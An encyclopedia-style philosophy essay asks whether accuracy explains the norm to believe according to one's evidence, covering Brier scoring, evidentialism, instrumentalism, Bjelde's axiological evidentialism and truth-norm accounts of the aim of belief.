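# Is accuracy the foundation of the norm to believe according to the evidence?

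## Accuracy, evidence, and what it means for one to ground the other

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and the standards for belief, widely agree that people should believe what their evidence supports, but they disagree about why. Some hold that this norm is basic and needs no explanation. Many others try to explain it in terms of accuracy, the closeness of belief to the truth, because they think evidence would hardly matter if it were not a guide to what is true.

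### The basic terms

Philosophers describe a person's opinions in two main ways, as outright beliefs and as credences. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates the difference with someone who reports an outright belief by saying "I think I switched off the gas" and a credence by saying "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas."

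An outright belief is accurate if it is true. A credence in a true proposition is more accurate the higher it is, and a credence in a false proposition is more accurate the lower it is. The ideal is a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.

Evidence is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Roughly, a person's evidence is whatever she has that indicates whether something is true, such as what she sees and remembers, what a witness told her, or a laboratory report.

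A belief is justified when it meets the standards for proper belief, and even a true belief can fail to meet them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a person who believes that the sky is blue because they read it in a horoscope. The belief is true but unjustified, because the horoscope is not a good reason to hold it. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) gave the name "evidentialism" to the view that the quality of the believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified.

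Finally, an epistemic norm is a standard for what to believe, or how confident to be, that does not depend on the practical benefits of believing. A patient might recover faster if she were certain she would recover, but that benefit is not evidence that she will, and it does not count under an epistemic norm. Some epistemic norms concern how opinions fit together. For example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. The norm at issue here concerns how opinions fit the evidence.

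### A well-supported error

Suppose a patient's test results make an infection 90% probable, and a physician who has seen them accordingly has a credence of 0.9 that the patient is infected. A colleague looks at the same results, ignores them, and settles on 0.1 for no reason. The patient turns out not to be infected.

A common way to measure the inaccuracy of a single credence is the Brier penalty, the squared distance between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false:

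$$\text{penalty} = (\text{credence} - \text{truth})^2$$

The physician's penalty is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and the colleague's is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The colleague's credence is far more accurate, even though the colleague had no basis for it.

The penalty is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they thought. Brier's formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and averages these sums over a series of forecasts, giving a score from 0 to 2. The physician would score 1.62 and the colleague 0.02. Philosophers often use the simpler penalty for one credence. Both formulas put the colleague ahead, as does any measure, with or without squaring, on which less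 confidence in a falsehood is more accurate.

So the two standards can give opposite verdicts. We apply the standard of evidence by looking at the physician's evidence, and the standard of accuracy by checking whether the patient is infected. The standards can also conflict for outright belief. If the physician believes that the patient is infected and the colleague believes the opposite, the better-supported belief is the false one.

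The two standards can be distinct and still be related. Suppose a hundred patients have the same test results and ninety of them are infected, as the results would lead one to expect. With a credence of 0.9 for each patient, the physician receives 90 penalties of 0.01 and 10 of 0.81, for a total of 9. With a credence of 0.1 for each patient, the colleague receives 90 penalties of 0.81 and 10 of 0.01, for a total of 73. No other fixed credence would have given a lower total than the physician's, which illustrates the property that makes the Brier penalty "strictly proper".

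The reason the physician should follow the evidence may be that doing so is the best available route to accuracy, but figures like these do not establish this. The physician's high credence about the uninfected patient was also justified, and anyone who gives this reason has to explain why success with the other ninety should count in favour of an opinion about her.

### Conforming and complying

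A third doctor has the same results but never weighs them. She settles on 0.9 because nine is her lucky number. Her credence is exactly what the evidence supports, yet something has gone wrong. In the terms of the philosopher Kurt Sylvan's *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism*, she conforms to the evidence without complying with it. Conforming means holding the opinion that the evidence favours, perhaps by luck, while complying means holding it because the evidence favours it.

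Epistemologists draw a closely related distinction between having justification for a belief and holding that belief justifiedly. Silva and Oliveira explain in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* that a person can have the first without holding the belief at all. She may know that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, but never conclude that he is home. If she does come to believe it, but on a whim, her belief is still not justified, however good her reasons for it are. On the usual account, a justified belief has to be based on the reasons that support it.

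Even a belief based on good evidence may not be justified. Silva and Oliveira discuss a case by John Turri in which two jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, hear the same murder trial. Both learn that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, and left fingerprints all over the weapon, and that several eyewitnesses placed him at the scene. Both conclude from these facts that he is guilty. Miss Proper does so because she sees that the facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, while Miss Improper does so because she reads in tea leaves that they do. Both beliefs rest on good evidence, but only Miss Proper's seems justified, since Miss Improper relies on tea leaves to judge what the evidence shows.

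On Sylvan's definition, a person complies with her reasons when her opinion comes from a disposition to form such opinions on reasons of that kind only if the reasons really favour them. Miss Improper has no such disposition, so the definition rightly excludes her. If the prosecution's case had been weak and the tea leaves just as encouraging, she would presumably still have voted to convict.

Lord and Sylvan, in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, conclude that believing for a good reason is more than believing for a reason that happens to be good. They compare it with sight. A man might hallucinate a burning house while the house happens to be on fire. His experience matches the facts, but he does not see the fire, because the match is an accident. Epistemologists disagree about what the missing connection is. An account on which the reasons cause the belief, for example, has to exclude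 cases in which they cause it by some freakish route. But most epistemologists accept that some connection is necessary, and "evidence-responsiveness" is a convenient name for forming and revising beliefs in a way that has it.

The accuracy of a single credence cannot explain why it is better to comply with the norm than merely to conform to it. The physician and the doctor with the lucky number have the same credence about the same patient, so they receive the same penalty, 0.81 if the patient is healthy and 0.01 if she is infected. Any score that depends only on a credence and the truth will rate them equally. An explanation based on accuracy therefore has to include something else, perhaps how well each doctor's habits would work with other patients, or what each habit amounts to as a way of treating the truth.

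### Two kinds of theory

A distinction from ethics helps clarify what it would mean for accuracy to explain, or "ground", the norm of following the evidence. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) argued that moral philosophers do two different jobs and often confuse them.

One job of a moral theory is to list the factors that make acts right or wrong. In Kagan's example, a woman is drowning and the only way to reach her is by boat. Rowing out would save her life, which counts in favour of doing it. If the only boat belongs to someone else, the theft counts against it. If the woman is the rescuer's wife, he may have a special obligation to her on top of the general one to save strangers. A theory at this level consists of a list of such factors and an account of how they weigh against one another. Kagan means it to explain what makes the act right or wrong, whether or not the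 rescuer decides that way.

The other job is to explain why those factors matter. A contractarian thinks moral rules are correct because rational bargainers would choose them under suitable conditions. A rule consequentialist thinks they are correct because they would have the best results overall. Both might accept a rule that forbids theft in most circumstances but permits it to save a life, and still disagree about what makes that rule correct.

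Sylvan applies the distinction to epistemology, using the terms "factoral" and "foundational". A factoral theory of justification specifies which factors make a belief justified. Evidentialism can be read as a factoral theory, with evidence as the factor. So can reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. A foundational theory explains why those factors justify beliefs. Someone who accepts evidentialism could still ask why evidence should have this role.

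The explanation in question is normative, not a definition of the word "justified" or a history of how people came to care about evidence. Calling a theory "foundational" does not mean that it is certain or beyond question. Kagan says explicitly that support can run in both directions, since a foundational theory gains credibility when it yields a plausible list of factors, and the list gains credibility when a plausible theory explains it.

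Two epistemologists can therefore agree about every case and still have a real disagreement about why complying with the evidence makes a belief justified. Suppose both count the physician's credence as justified, reject the colleague's and the lucky-number doctor's, find fault with Miss Improper but not with Miss Proper, and agree about every further example. One says that complying with the evidence justifies a belief because people who do so end up with more accurate beliefs. The other says that it does so because to comply with the evidence is to respect the truth, whatever the results. They hold the same factoral theory, so no new example will decide between them.

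This situation is plausible. Sylvan points out that a flexible enough consequentialist, someone who explains rightness by good results, can adjust the theory to match almost any set of verdicts, and takes this as a reason to compare the explanations themselves instead of arguing over cases. Agreement on every case is still an idealisation, and two explanations that agree on familiar cases may well disagree on unfamiliar ones. As Kagan notes, people's intuitions about factors leave much unsettled, including a factor's exact boundaries and how it trades off against others, and a developed foundational theory would help to settle these questions. Comparing explanations could therefore matter even to a sceptic who thinks an explanation is worth the effort only if it makes a difference to what someone should believe.

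### The question and the candidate answers

The question is whether accuracy explains why evidence should govern belief. That evidence should govern belief is not in dispute, and neither is the claim that people who follow their evidence are usually closer to the truth than people who do not.

One well-known view appears to force the answer yes. Veritism is the view that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value; according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, the name comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If veritism is true, every other virtue a belief can have must get its worth from accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* applies this to the apparent virtue of matching one's credences to the strength of one's evidence: a veritist has to derive that virtue from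 accuracy or else deny that it is one. But veritism identifies the value without specifying how the norm is supposed to follow from it, and philosophers who accept it disagree on exactly that point. Others reject it. Moretti, Hartl and Gyarmathy, in *The Value of Truth*, survey much of the field, and among the answers on offer are these:

- That we should follow the evidence is a bedrock fact about belief, with nothing deeper to explain it.
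- Belief has truth as its aim, and evidence governs belief because it indicates whether a given belief would meet that aim.
- Accurate belief is a good to be promoted, and following the evidence is justified by its tendency to promote it.
- Accuracy is a value that calls for respect before it calls for promotion, and believing on the evidence is how a person respects it.
- No account based on truth can explain everything about rational belief, so that at least part of the authority of evidence has another source.

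## Whether following the evidence needs any further justification

A philosopher who thinks the norm to follow the evidence is fundamental can agree that evidence indicates what is true. She denies only that this explains why beliefs should fit the evidence. Feldman and Conee's evidentialism is the obvious starting point for this view.

### The evidentialist standard

According to Feldman and Conee, a person is justified in taking an attitude towards a proposition at a time if and only if the attitude fits the evidence she has then. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement, and they give an example of each. Someone with normal eyesight who looks at a lush lawn in broad daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of her. Everyone should suspend judgement about whether the number of ducks in the world is even or odd, because nobody's evidence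 favours either answer. Anyone who has tasted sugar is justified in disbelieving that it is sour.

Feldman and Conee hold that how a person came by her evidence makes no difference to whether her belief is justified. In an example of Hilary Kornblith's that they discuss, a conceited young physicist presents a paper and fails even to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified, because he has inquired irresponsibly. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really has no idea that anyone is objecting, his evidence hasn't changed, and so neither has the justification for his belief. They grant that he may lack intellectual integrity, but they consider this a fault in him rather than in his belief.

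The effects of a belief make no difference either, even when they are good for knowledge. For example, a sick scientist's unsupported confidence that he will recover might help him return to his research.

Feldman and Conee add a second standard to mark the difference between conforming to the evidence and complying with it. If Alfred has strong evidence for a proposition but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence that expresses it, they call his belief justified but not "well-founded".

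Feldman and Conee also consider whether the norm to follow the evidence rests on a duty to seek the truth. Roderick Chisholm held that people must try their best to believe all and only the truths among the propositions they consider. Feldman and Conee find "trying one's best" ambiguous. If it means trying in whatever way will succeed, then a reckless guess that happens to be right is justified, which is plainly wrong. If it means trying to believe what the evidence supports, the requirement is nearly the same as their own standard.

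In this reply, they agree that fitting one's beliefs to the evidence is the best way to use it in pursuit of the truth, and someone else could say that this is why evidence matters. They defend the standard mostly by showing that it sorts examples correctly, which a theory can do whether or not something deeper explains it.

### Two demands for a deeper reason

Someone who asks why she should follow the evidence may be asking why evidence, rather than comfort or tradition, justifies a belief. Or she may accept that it does and ask why she should care whether her beliefs are justified. These questions differ in the same way that asking what makes a chess move good differs from asking why anyone should try to play well.

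In *Epistemic Rationality and Epistemic Normativity* (2018), Patrick Bondy separates the question of why epistemic reasons consist of evidence from the question of what gives those reasons their force, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains. On his view, what it is rational to believe does not depend on anyone's goals, but whether a person ought to believe it depends on whether she has a reason to get to the truth about the matter. In Syndicate's summary, people normally have such a reason but sometimes do not.

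Philosophers often use the term "authority" when they discuss why anyone should care about a standard. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) contrast "authoritative" normativity with a merely "generic" kind. Any set of rules has the generic kind, even the rules of a game nobody has reason to play, because people can follow or break them. Whether anyone has real reason to follow the rules is a further question.

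Feldman and Conee do not defend following the evidence on practical grounds. They borrow a case from John Heil in which Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband, Burt, is seeing another woman. If she believed it, her behaviour would end a marriage that she would be better off keeping. They conclude that Sally epistemically ought to believe it, at least to some degree, and prudentially ought not to. They also deny that people always have a moral obligation to believe what the evidence supports. On this they disagree with the Victorian writer W. K. Clifford, whose maxim, quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that believing on insufficient evidence is always wrong.

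### The charge of incompleteness

Sylvan argues that evidentialism and other theories that explain justification by reasons are incomplete because their defenders have not plausibly explained why respecting the evidence matters. He finds it hard to believe that it matters fundamentally. We seem to care about evidence only because we care about something else, which he takes to be the truth. He suspects that evidentialists have avoided this explanation for fear of ending up as reliabilists. His own theory, on which following the evidence is a way of respecting accuracy, is meant to give them a truth-based explanation without making them reliabilists.

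The charge has some intuitive force. If someone discovered that a type of laboratory report had no connection with whether patients were infected, she would stop consulting those reports, and she would not think she had lost anything of value besides a guide to infection. An evidentialist can accept this, however, because a report with no connection to infection is not evidence of infection. The example illustrates what evidence is, but it does not show that evidence matters because truth is valuable.

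Sylvan's remark about what we care about also bears more directly on one of the two demands than on the other. If people care about evidence only for the sake of truth, that helps explain why the standard matters to them, but it does not immediately follow that truth explains why evidence is what makes a belief justified. Similarly, a cook may care about a recipe only because she wants to please her guests, but a soufflé is good because of its texture and flavour.

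A more specific version of the charge concerns how much evidence a justified belief needs. Magalotti takes up a challenge from Laurence BonJour. Even if intuitions about cases settled on a particular degree of support as enough, that degree would still be arbitrary in an important sense, because nothing would explain why it is required rather than a slightly higher or lower one.

A theory based on accuracy can at least begin to explain why belief requires a certain probability. If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true belief is good, then believing has a positive expected value only when the probability of truth is above 0.9. The ratio of nine to one then needs its own explanation, so the theory may only have moved the arbitrariness from the threshold to the ratio. Still, a dispute about how to weigh gaining truths against avoiding errors is more intelligible than one about a bare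 threshold.

### Evidence as a bedrock rule

One reply to Sylvan is that it is a mistake to ask for a further explanation. Sylvan calls this position "brute deontology". On this view, a justified belief is justified because it conforms to the norm of belief, and nothing explains why that norm holds. He illustrates it with an idea from Jonathan Sutton (2007), that the norm is to believe only what one knows, and cites John Gibbons (2013) for a more sophisticated theory of the same sort. Few moral philosophers now defend brute rules, but Sylvan thinks the approach may be a more serious option in epistemology.

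The content of the rule matters. Suppose the physician whose test results misled her believes outright that her patient is infected. Her belief is false, so it isn't knowledge. She has therefore violated the knowledge rule, and a defender of that rule has to say either that her belief is unjustified or that she has an excuse. A rule requiring belief to fit the evidence has the simpler implication that she believed as she should.

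On the bedrock view, nothing explains why evidence is the right factor. This is not in itself an objection, because all explanations stop somewhere, and a veritist who explains the importance of evidence by the value of accuracy may be unable to explain why accuracy is valuable. Critics must argue that evidence is a worse place to stop. Sylvan thinks it is, because a concern for evidence looks derivative while a concern for truth does not. Defenders of the bedrock view can only reply that it does not look that way to them, or argue that truth is no more basic than evidence.

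People who treat the rule of following the evidence as bedrock also have little to offer someone who accepts the rule and wonders why she should follow it. They can say that her question makes no sense, as some people say about asking why one should be moral. But many rules give no one a reason to follow them, and calling this rule bedrock does not show that it gives us one.

### People who do not want the truth

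Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that people have reason to follow the evidence because doing so serves their own goals, in particular the goal of having true beliefs. It is one way to explain the norm in terms of accuracy. Thomas Kelly published an influential critique of the view in 2003, based on the fact that people do not want the truth about everything.

Kelly has no goal of finding out whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Yet if he came across strong evidence about either, he would have a reason to believe what it supported. In another of his examples, Kelly has not seen a film and wants not to know how it ends, but an acquaintance who has seen it blurts out the ending before he can stop her. Her word is good evidence, but believing it will serve none of his goals and will frustrate one of them. If his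 reasons for belief depended on his goals, he would apparently have no reason to believe her.

But he does have a reason. If he heard from a reliable witness that the hero dies and went on believing that the hero survives, he would be making a mistake. His reason for believing the witness also seems to be the same as that of a friend who had begged to hear the ending. The friend's curiosity explains why she asked, but it does not make the testimony better evidence.

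An instrumentalist might say that Kelly has a general goal of believing truths, which covers the film along with everything else. This is hard to reconcile with the example, since he would rather not know this particular truth. Others have appealed to the goals of the community, which has an interest in its members believing what the evidence supports, even when one member has no interest in the matter. This fits the example better, but it raises the question of why an individual should adopt the group's goals when they conflict with his own. The boldest response is to accept that Kelly has no genuine reason to believe the ending, and to explain why he appears to have one.

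Kelly's example is strong evidence that the norm applies to people whatever they want, which counts against basing it on their desires. But the example does not show that the norm has no basis in truth, because accuracy might be valuable whether or not anyone desires it. A veritist who holds this view can say that Kelly's new belief is epistemically good even though he would have been happier without it.

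### Evidential support as the fundamental value

A more ambitious reply to Sylvan is that evidentialists can give explanations as deep as their opponents'. In *Anything but the truth*, Bjelde (2020) defends "axiological evidentialism", a view about value that gives evidential support the role that veritists give to truth. Bjelde counts a value as fundamental in a field if it figures in the best explanations of the evaluations made there. The paper begins with evaluations that everyone regards as epistemic. Veritists and evidentialists can each explain simply why these evaluations hold when they do.

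| Evaluation | Explanation by truth | Explanation by evidential support |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is justified | It is likely to be true | The believer's evidence supports it |
| The belief is rational | It comes from methods likely to yield true beliefs | It comes from methods that yield supported beliefs |
| The belief has a basis in good evidence | The evidence makes it likely to be true | The evidence supports it |
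| The belief is knowledge | It tracks the truth | It is true and the evidence adequately supports it |

Bjelde then presents a dilemma. Any explanation of these evaluations in terms of truth and its counterpart in terms of evidential support either make the same predictions about which beliefs are justified, rational and so on, or make different ones.

If the two explanations make the same predictions, the one based on truth seems to have no advantage. They will make the same predictions about justification if a belief's being likely to be true just consists in its being supported by the evidence.

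When evidentialism and the simple explanation by truth predict different things, Bjelde thinks evidentialism's predictions are usually better. The standard example comes from BonJour. A man has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, and he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is likely to be true, so the simple explanation by truth implies that it is justified. Most evidentialists think it is not, because the man has no reason to hold it.

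A veritist might reply that truth gives the deeper explanation even when the predictions are the same. Richard Pettigrew, for example, has tried to derive norms of evidence from the value of accuracy, and a derived norm is better understood than one that people simply accept. Bjelde answers that evidentialists can derive norms too. If evidential support is valuable, then believing what the evidence supports respects that value. The same value could explain why inquirers generally have more reason to investigate an open question than one that strong evidence has settled, because investigating the open question respects evidence they do not yet have, while reopening the settled one fails to value the evidence they do have.

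This answers the complaint that evidentialists have nothing to say beyond "follow the evidence", although the explanation of belief is rather thin. We don't learn much from being told that we should believe what the evidence supports because evidential support is valuable. The veritist's explanation connects two different things by deriving the importance of an indicator from the importance of what it indicates. Bjelde's treatment of inquiry is more informative, because it uses one value to explain both what people should believe and what they should investigate.

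Veritists also claim that they can explain why we want our beliefs to be justified, and that evidentialists cannot. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm argue that we want justified beliefs only because we think they are more likely to be true, which is close to Sylvan's point about what we care about. Bjelde accepts that this explanation may be correct but denies that it is relevant, because a reason to want a belief is a practical reason, like the reason in Pascal's wager to want to believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward. On this view, true beliefs are valuable, but their value is not epistemic.

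Bjelde also says that calling a belief accurate or true is no more an epistemic evaluation than calling it beautiful. When such remarks do have epistemic significance, they can be criticisms, as when someone calls a belief a lucky guess. Bjelde does not treat knowledge as an exception, even though only true beliefs amount to knowledge. Bjelde argues that we need to explain why a given true belief amounts to knowledge, and that evidential support can explain this without treating truth as a separate value.

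An experiment by John Turri poses a different problem. Participants read about Maria, who owns more than ten thousand watches and relies on an extremely accurate but imperfect inventory. Someone asks her whether she owns a particular Rolex, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that she owns it and others that she does not. The first group was significantly more likely to agree that Maria's evidence justified her belief, which suggests that ordinary judgements about justification are sensitive to truth as well as evidence.

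Bjelde has two responses. The first is Mikkel Gerken's explanation that the pattern reflects outcome bias, the tendency to think better of a decision that turned out well. The second is that the participants may have been reasoning sensibly from very little information, since an inventory that is wrong about the watch is some evidence that Maria's sources are less reliable than the story suggests. Either explanation would account for the result without making truth part of what justifies a belief, although the data do not show which is right.

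Bjelde acknowledges that the main argument has limits. The verdict on the clairvoyant assumes that justification requires evidential support, which Bjelde finds plausible but does not argue for. More importantly, the argument depends on what counts as epistemic. William Alston held that to evaluate something epistemically is to judge how well it serves the goal of acquiring true beliefs, which would make truth central from the start. Bjelde prefers to define the epistemic in terms of evidence, as Feldman does in some of his writings, but says it is not clear how to argue for either choice. Readers who count "her belief is accurate" as an epistemic evaluation need not accept the conclusion.

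Bjelde also concedes that the two kinds of explanation might be equally good, and assumes that neither truth nor evidential support would then be the fundamental value. A veritist could dispute that assumption, but even if it is right, a tie would rule out evidential support as the fundamental value along with truth. The argument is therefore better as a challenge to veritism than as proof that evidence is fundamental. It also doesn't explain why anyone should care about evidential support, since Bjelde classes our reasons for wanting evidentially supported beliefs as practical.

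### The authority of evidence

Some philosophers conclude that evidence alone does not give a person a reason to believe. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argues that she also needs some further reason, such as a moral or prudential one, to form a true belief about the matter. On this view, the result of the film example changes. The acquaintance's remark is evidence about the ending, but it gives Kelly no reason to believe what the acquaintance said unless he has some such reason to know the ending.

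Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, keep epistemic reasons but give them a more limited role. They illustrate this with a chess player whose best move is to advance a knight, and a passer-by who threatens to punch her on the nose if she does. Chess has no standard for weighing a better position against a sore nose. She can still ask how much the move would improve her chances of winning, which is a question about chess, and how much winning matters to her, which is a practical one. Chess reasons determine which move is correct, but whether she should make it depends on her practical reasons.

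Maguire and Woods think that belief works in the same way. On their view, epistemic reasons are a kind of normative reason, and they determine which belief is correct, that is, well supported. But only practical reasons are authoritative, meaning that they explain what a person "just plain ought" to believe. In Sally's case, the evidence would settle which belief about Burt is correct but not whether she ought to have it. People often have practical reasons to believe correctly, because well-supported beliefs help them get around in the world. They have much less practical reason to have a well-supported belief about how often the letter "e" occurs in a paragraph.

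This account can explain an observation by Selim Berker that might otherwise seem to rule out any practical reasons for belief. A person may choose either of two options when the practical reasons for them are equally strong, but she has to suspend judgement when the evidence for and against a proposition is equally strong. Maguire and Woods accept this difference and attribute it to the different roles of the two sorts of reasons.

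The comparison with games is the weakest part of the view. Nobody can give up having beliefs the way a player can give up chess. Someone who makes a bad knight move to avoid a punch can also know that the move is bad, while it is much harder for Sally to judge that the evidence strongly supports Burt's infidelity and still sincerely believe that he is faithful. *Why Belief is No Game (2021)*, a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, rejects the view as misguided. Kiesewetter (2021), in *Are epistemic reasons normative?*, defends the widely held view that epistemic reasons are normative in the same way as prudential and moral reasons, and challenges opponents to say what other sort of reasons they could be. Maguire and Woods have an answer, since they compare epistemic reasons to the reasons that make a chess move correct. Whether that answer is adequate depends on whether the difference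 between belief and a game matters here.

The most direct defence of following the evidence is that when evidence is strong, very little else is needed for someone to have a reason to believe. This position, sometimes called evidential minimalism, faces the difficulty that any piece of evidence supports endlessly many propositions. Daniel Whiting points out that evidence that the cakes are burning is also evidence that no dancing monkey occupies the space where the cakes are. It would be absurd to demand that the cook believe all such things. Minimalists therefore add modest conditions. Kiesewetter holds that a person with sufficient evidence for a proposition is rationally required to believe it if she attends to it. The cook has never thought about the monkey, so she violates no requirement.

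Critics can ask whether even this is too demanding. Suppose a friend points out to Anna that, since her name is Anna, it follows that either her name is Anna or aliens exist. She sees that this follows, then forgets it without forming a lasting belief. Hardly anyone would criticise her, although she had conclusive evidence and attended to the question. If violating a genuine requirement should open a person to fair criticism, she does not seem to have violated one.

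The minimalist has a better case if the requirement only governs what to believe when one takes a view. Anna may ignore the proposition, but if she considers it and concludes that it is false, she has made a mistake, and her lack of interest does not excuse it. Kelly could have covered his ears, but once he has heard the ending, he cannot reasonably believe that the film ends differently. This weaker requirement fits both examples without assuming that anyone wants the truth about aliens or films. It will not persuade Maguire and Woods, who can agree that Anna has made a mistake but compare it to a bad move in chess.

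To answer them, a defender of evidence would have to show that our reason to follow it comes from something harder to opt out of than a game. That source might be the nature of belief itself, though Horst, who defends this kind of view in *In Defense of Constitutivism About Epistemic Normativity*, has to answer the objection that a standard built into an attitude is never enough to give anyone a reason to meet it.

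## Accuracy as the aim of belief

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams claimed that "belief aims at truth". If he was right, the norm to follow the evidence might come from the nature of belief itself. That aim would apply to anyone who believes something, including people who, like Kelly with his film, would rather not know the truth. Evidence would matter because it indicates whether a belief meets that aim.

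According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, defenders of the claim that belief aims at accuracy think this aim is part of what a belief is and distinguishes beliefs from attitudes such as desire and imagining. They disagree about what "aim" means.

### Three versions of the claim

One version of the claim that belief aims at accuracy concerns how people form and revise beliefs. A detective may assume that the butler is guilty to see what follows, and keep the assumption as long as it is useful, whether or not she thinks it is true. But if she believes that he is guilty, evidence that he was abroad at the time will tend to make her give up the belief. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, describe this difference by saying that belief is "regulated for truth".

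Velleman once thought that a standard of correctness followed from this regulation. If a person accepts a proposition with the goal of accepting it only if it is true, her acceptance fails by her own standard when the proposition is false. This explanation would be attractive because having a goal is a psychological fact, so we could explain how a norm arises without assuming one at the start.

But many beliefs do not come from goals. Someone who opens the curtains and sees rain does not set out to discover the weather. Vermaire (2024) argues that people do not pursue truth as an aim even when they make inferences, such as when someone concludes from her other beliefs that she can't buy gin today. To cover beliefs like the one about the rain, Velleman had to count any mechanism that tracks the truth as aiming at it. The standard of correctness then no longer follows from the aim. The width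 of a tree's rings tracks rainfall, but a wide ring in a dry year is not a mistake. Shah made the general point that how something is regulated need not determine how it ought to turn out, and Velleman gave up deriving the standard from the aim.

Shah and Velleman defend a second version, on which the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness as well as regulation for truth. To think of an attitude as a belief is, in part, to count it as correct if and only if it is true. Their argument starts from a feature of deliberation they call transparency. When a president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener may ask herself whether to believe it. That question gives way to the question whether Iraq is harbouring them, and once she has answered this, she has nothing left to decide. Deciding whether to assume it for the sake of argument is different, since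 people can have good reason to assume things they know to be false.

Shah and Velleman argue that regulation alone cannot explain transparency. Wishful thinking sometimes influences beliefs, so the regulation must be loose enough to allow for it. But if it is that loose, someone deciding what to believe should be able to give some weight to whether the belief would be pleasant, and she can't. If the regulation were strict enough to prevent this, wishful beliefs would not be beliefs at all. A standard of correctness avoids the problem because it applies only when someone reasons using the concept of belief, so her hopes can still affect what she believes at other times.

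It isn't obvious, however, that a standard can explain so much. People often accept a norm and still weigh it against other things, as when someone who thinks lying is wrong considers lying to spare a friend's feelings. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) argue that the most plausible account of the norm on belief cannot explain transparency, and that accounts that might explain it are implausible. Whiting (2013), in *Reasons for Belief, Reasons for Action, the Aim of Belief*, raises a similar problem for aims. Barton, a playwright, knows that believing the critics loved his play would make him happy. He aims both to be happy and to believe the truth, and the problem is to explain why only the second aim bears on what to believe. Whiting thinks it does not help to say that the aim of truth is essential to belief, because even if that aim is also essential to assertion, people treat the risk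 of giving offence as a reason to assert something false.

Ralph Wedgwood defends a third and more ambitious version. He treats talk of aiming as a metaphor for the norm that only true beliefs are correct, and he uses this norm to explain others, including the norms of rational belief. In *Epistemic Teleology*, he assumes that the principles governing belief rest on facts about a kind of value that true beliefs have. The first two versions mainly explain how belief differs from other attitudes, while Wedgwood's would also explain what makes a belief rational.

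### From the truth norm to the evidence

The standard that these philosophers have in mind is usually known as the truth norm. With "p" standing for any proposition, it is:

*A belief that p is correct if and only if p.*

The belief that a patient is infected, for example, is correct if she is infected and incorrect if she isn't. The formula does not mention the believer's evidence, so the norm to follow the evidence has to come from an argument, roughly this one:

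1. A belief that p is correct if and only if p.
2. Someone considering whether to believe that p should therefore try to believe it if it is true, and not if it is false.
3. She cannot compare the belief with the facts directly, and has only her evidence to go on.
4. Evidence that p is true indicates that a belief that p would be correct.
5. So she should believe that p if her evidence supports it strongly enough, disbelieve it if her evidence supports the opposite strongly enough, and otherwise suspend judgement.

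The last step is a large one, because it turns a standard that nobody can check directly into guidance. If the physician whose test results misled her believes outright that her patient is infected, her belief is incorrect by the truth norm, but according to the argument she should have it. Defenders reconcile these verdicts by distinguishing what a person should do given all the facts (the objective "ought") from what she should do given her information (the subjective "ought"). For example, a doctor who prescribes the drug that her evidence favours does what she should in the subjective sense, even if the patient has an allergy that nobody could have detected. Raleigh (2013), in *Belief norms and blindspots*, argues that once we accept this distinction, norms of truth and norms of evidence need not be in any worrying tension.

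Still, the distinction does not explain why the subjective "ought" follows the evidence. That requires the further principle that people who cannot tell directly whether they will meet a standard should rely on the best indications they have. This is very plausible, but it isn't part of the truth norm, and a critic could say that this principle introduces the authority of evidence into the argument. The defender's best answer is that the principle applies to the pursuit of any aim under uncertainty, so it assumes nothing special about belief.

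The phrase "strongly enough" also needs an explanation. The truth norm does not determine how bad a false belief is compared with a missed truth, and someone who believed nothing would have no incorrect beliefs. The problem is greater for credences. The physician's credence of 0.9 falls short of perfect accuracy whether or not her patient is infected, so we cannot show from the ideal of perfect accuracy alone that 0.9 was the right response to her test results.

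### McHugh's route through the value of truth

Conor McHugh suggested in 2012 that the value of truth could fill the gap between truth and evidence. Piazza develops this suggestion in *The Value of Truth and the Normativity of Evidence*, starting from the general principle that if something is good, any fact that is a reason to think a course of action would help bring it about is also a reason to take that course.

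Suppose that true belief is good. Evidence that the patient is infected is a reason to think that the belief that she is infected would be true, so by the principle it is a reason to hold that belief. Piazza adds that a person who has a reason to prefer one option to the others ought to choose that option if she chooses at all. It follows that anyone who deliberates about whether the patient is infected ought to believe that the patient is infected if the evidence supports this, and the same reasoning applies to disbelief.

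Balanced evidence is harder to account for. The right response to it, as in Feldman and Conee's example of the ducks, is to suspend judgement. But suspending judgement cannot give anyone a true belief, so the principle provides no reason to do it. McHugh's matching principle is that a reason to think an action would lead to something bad is a reason not to do it. This does not help either, because evidence that a belief would be false is a reason to believe the opposite.

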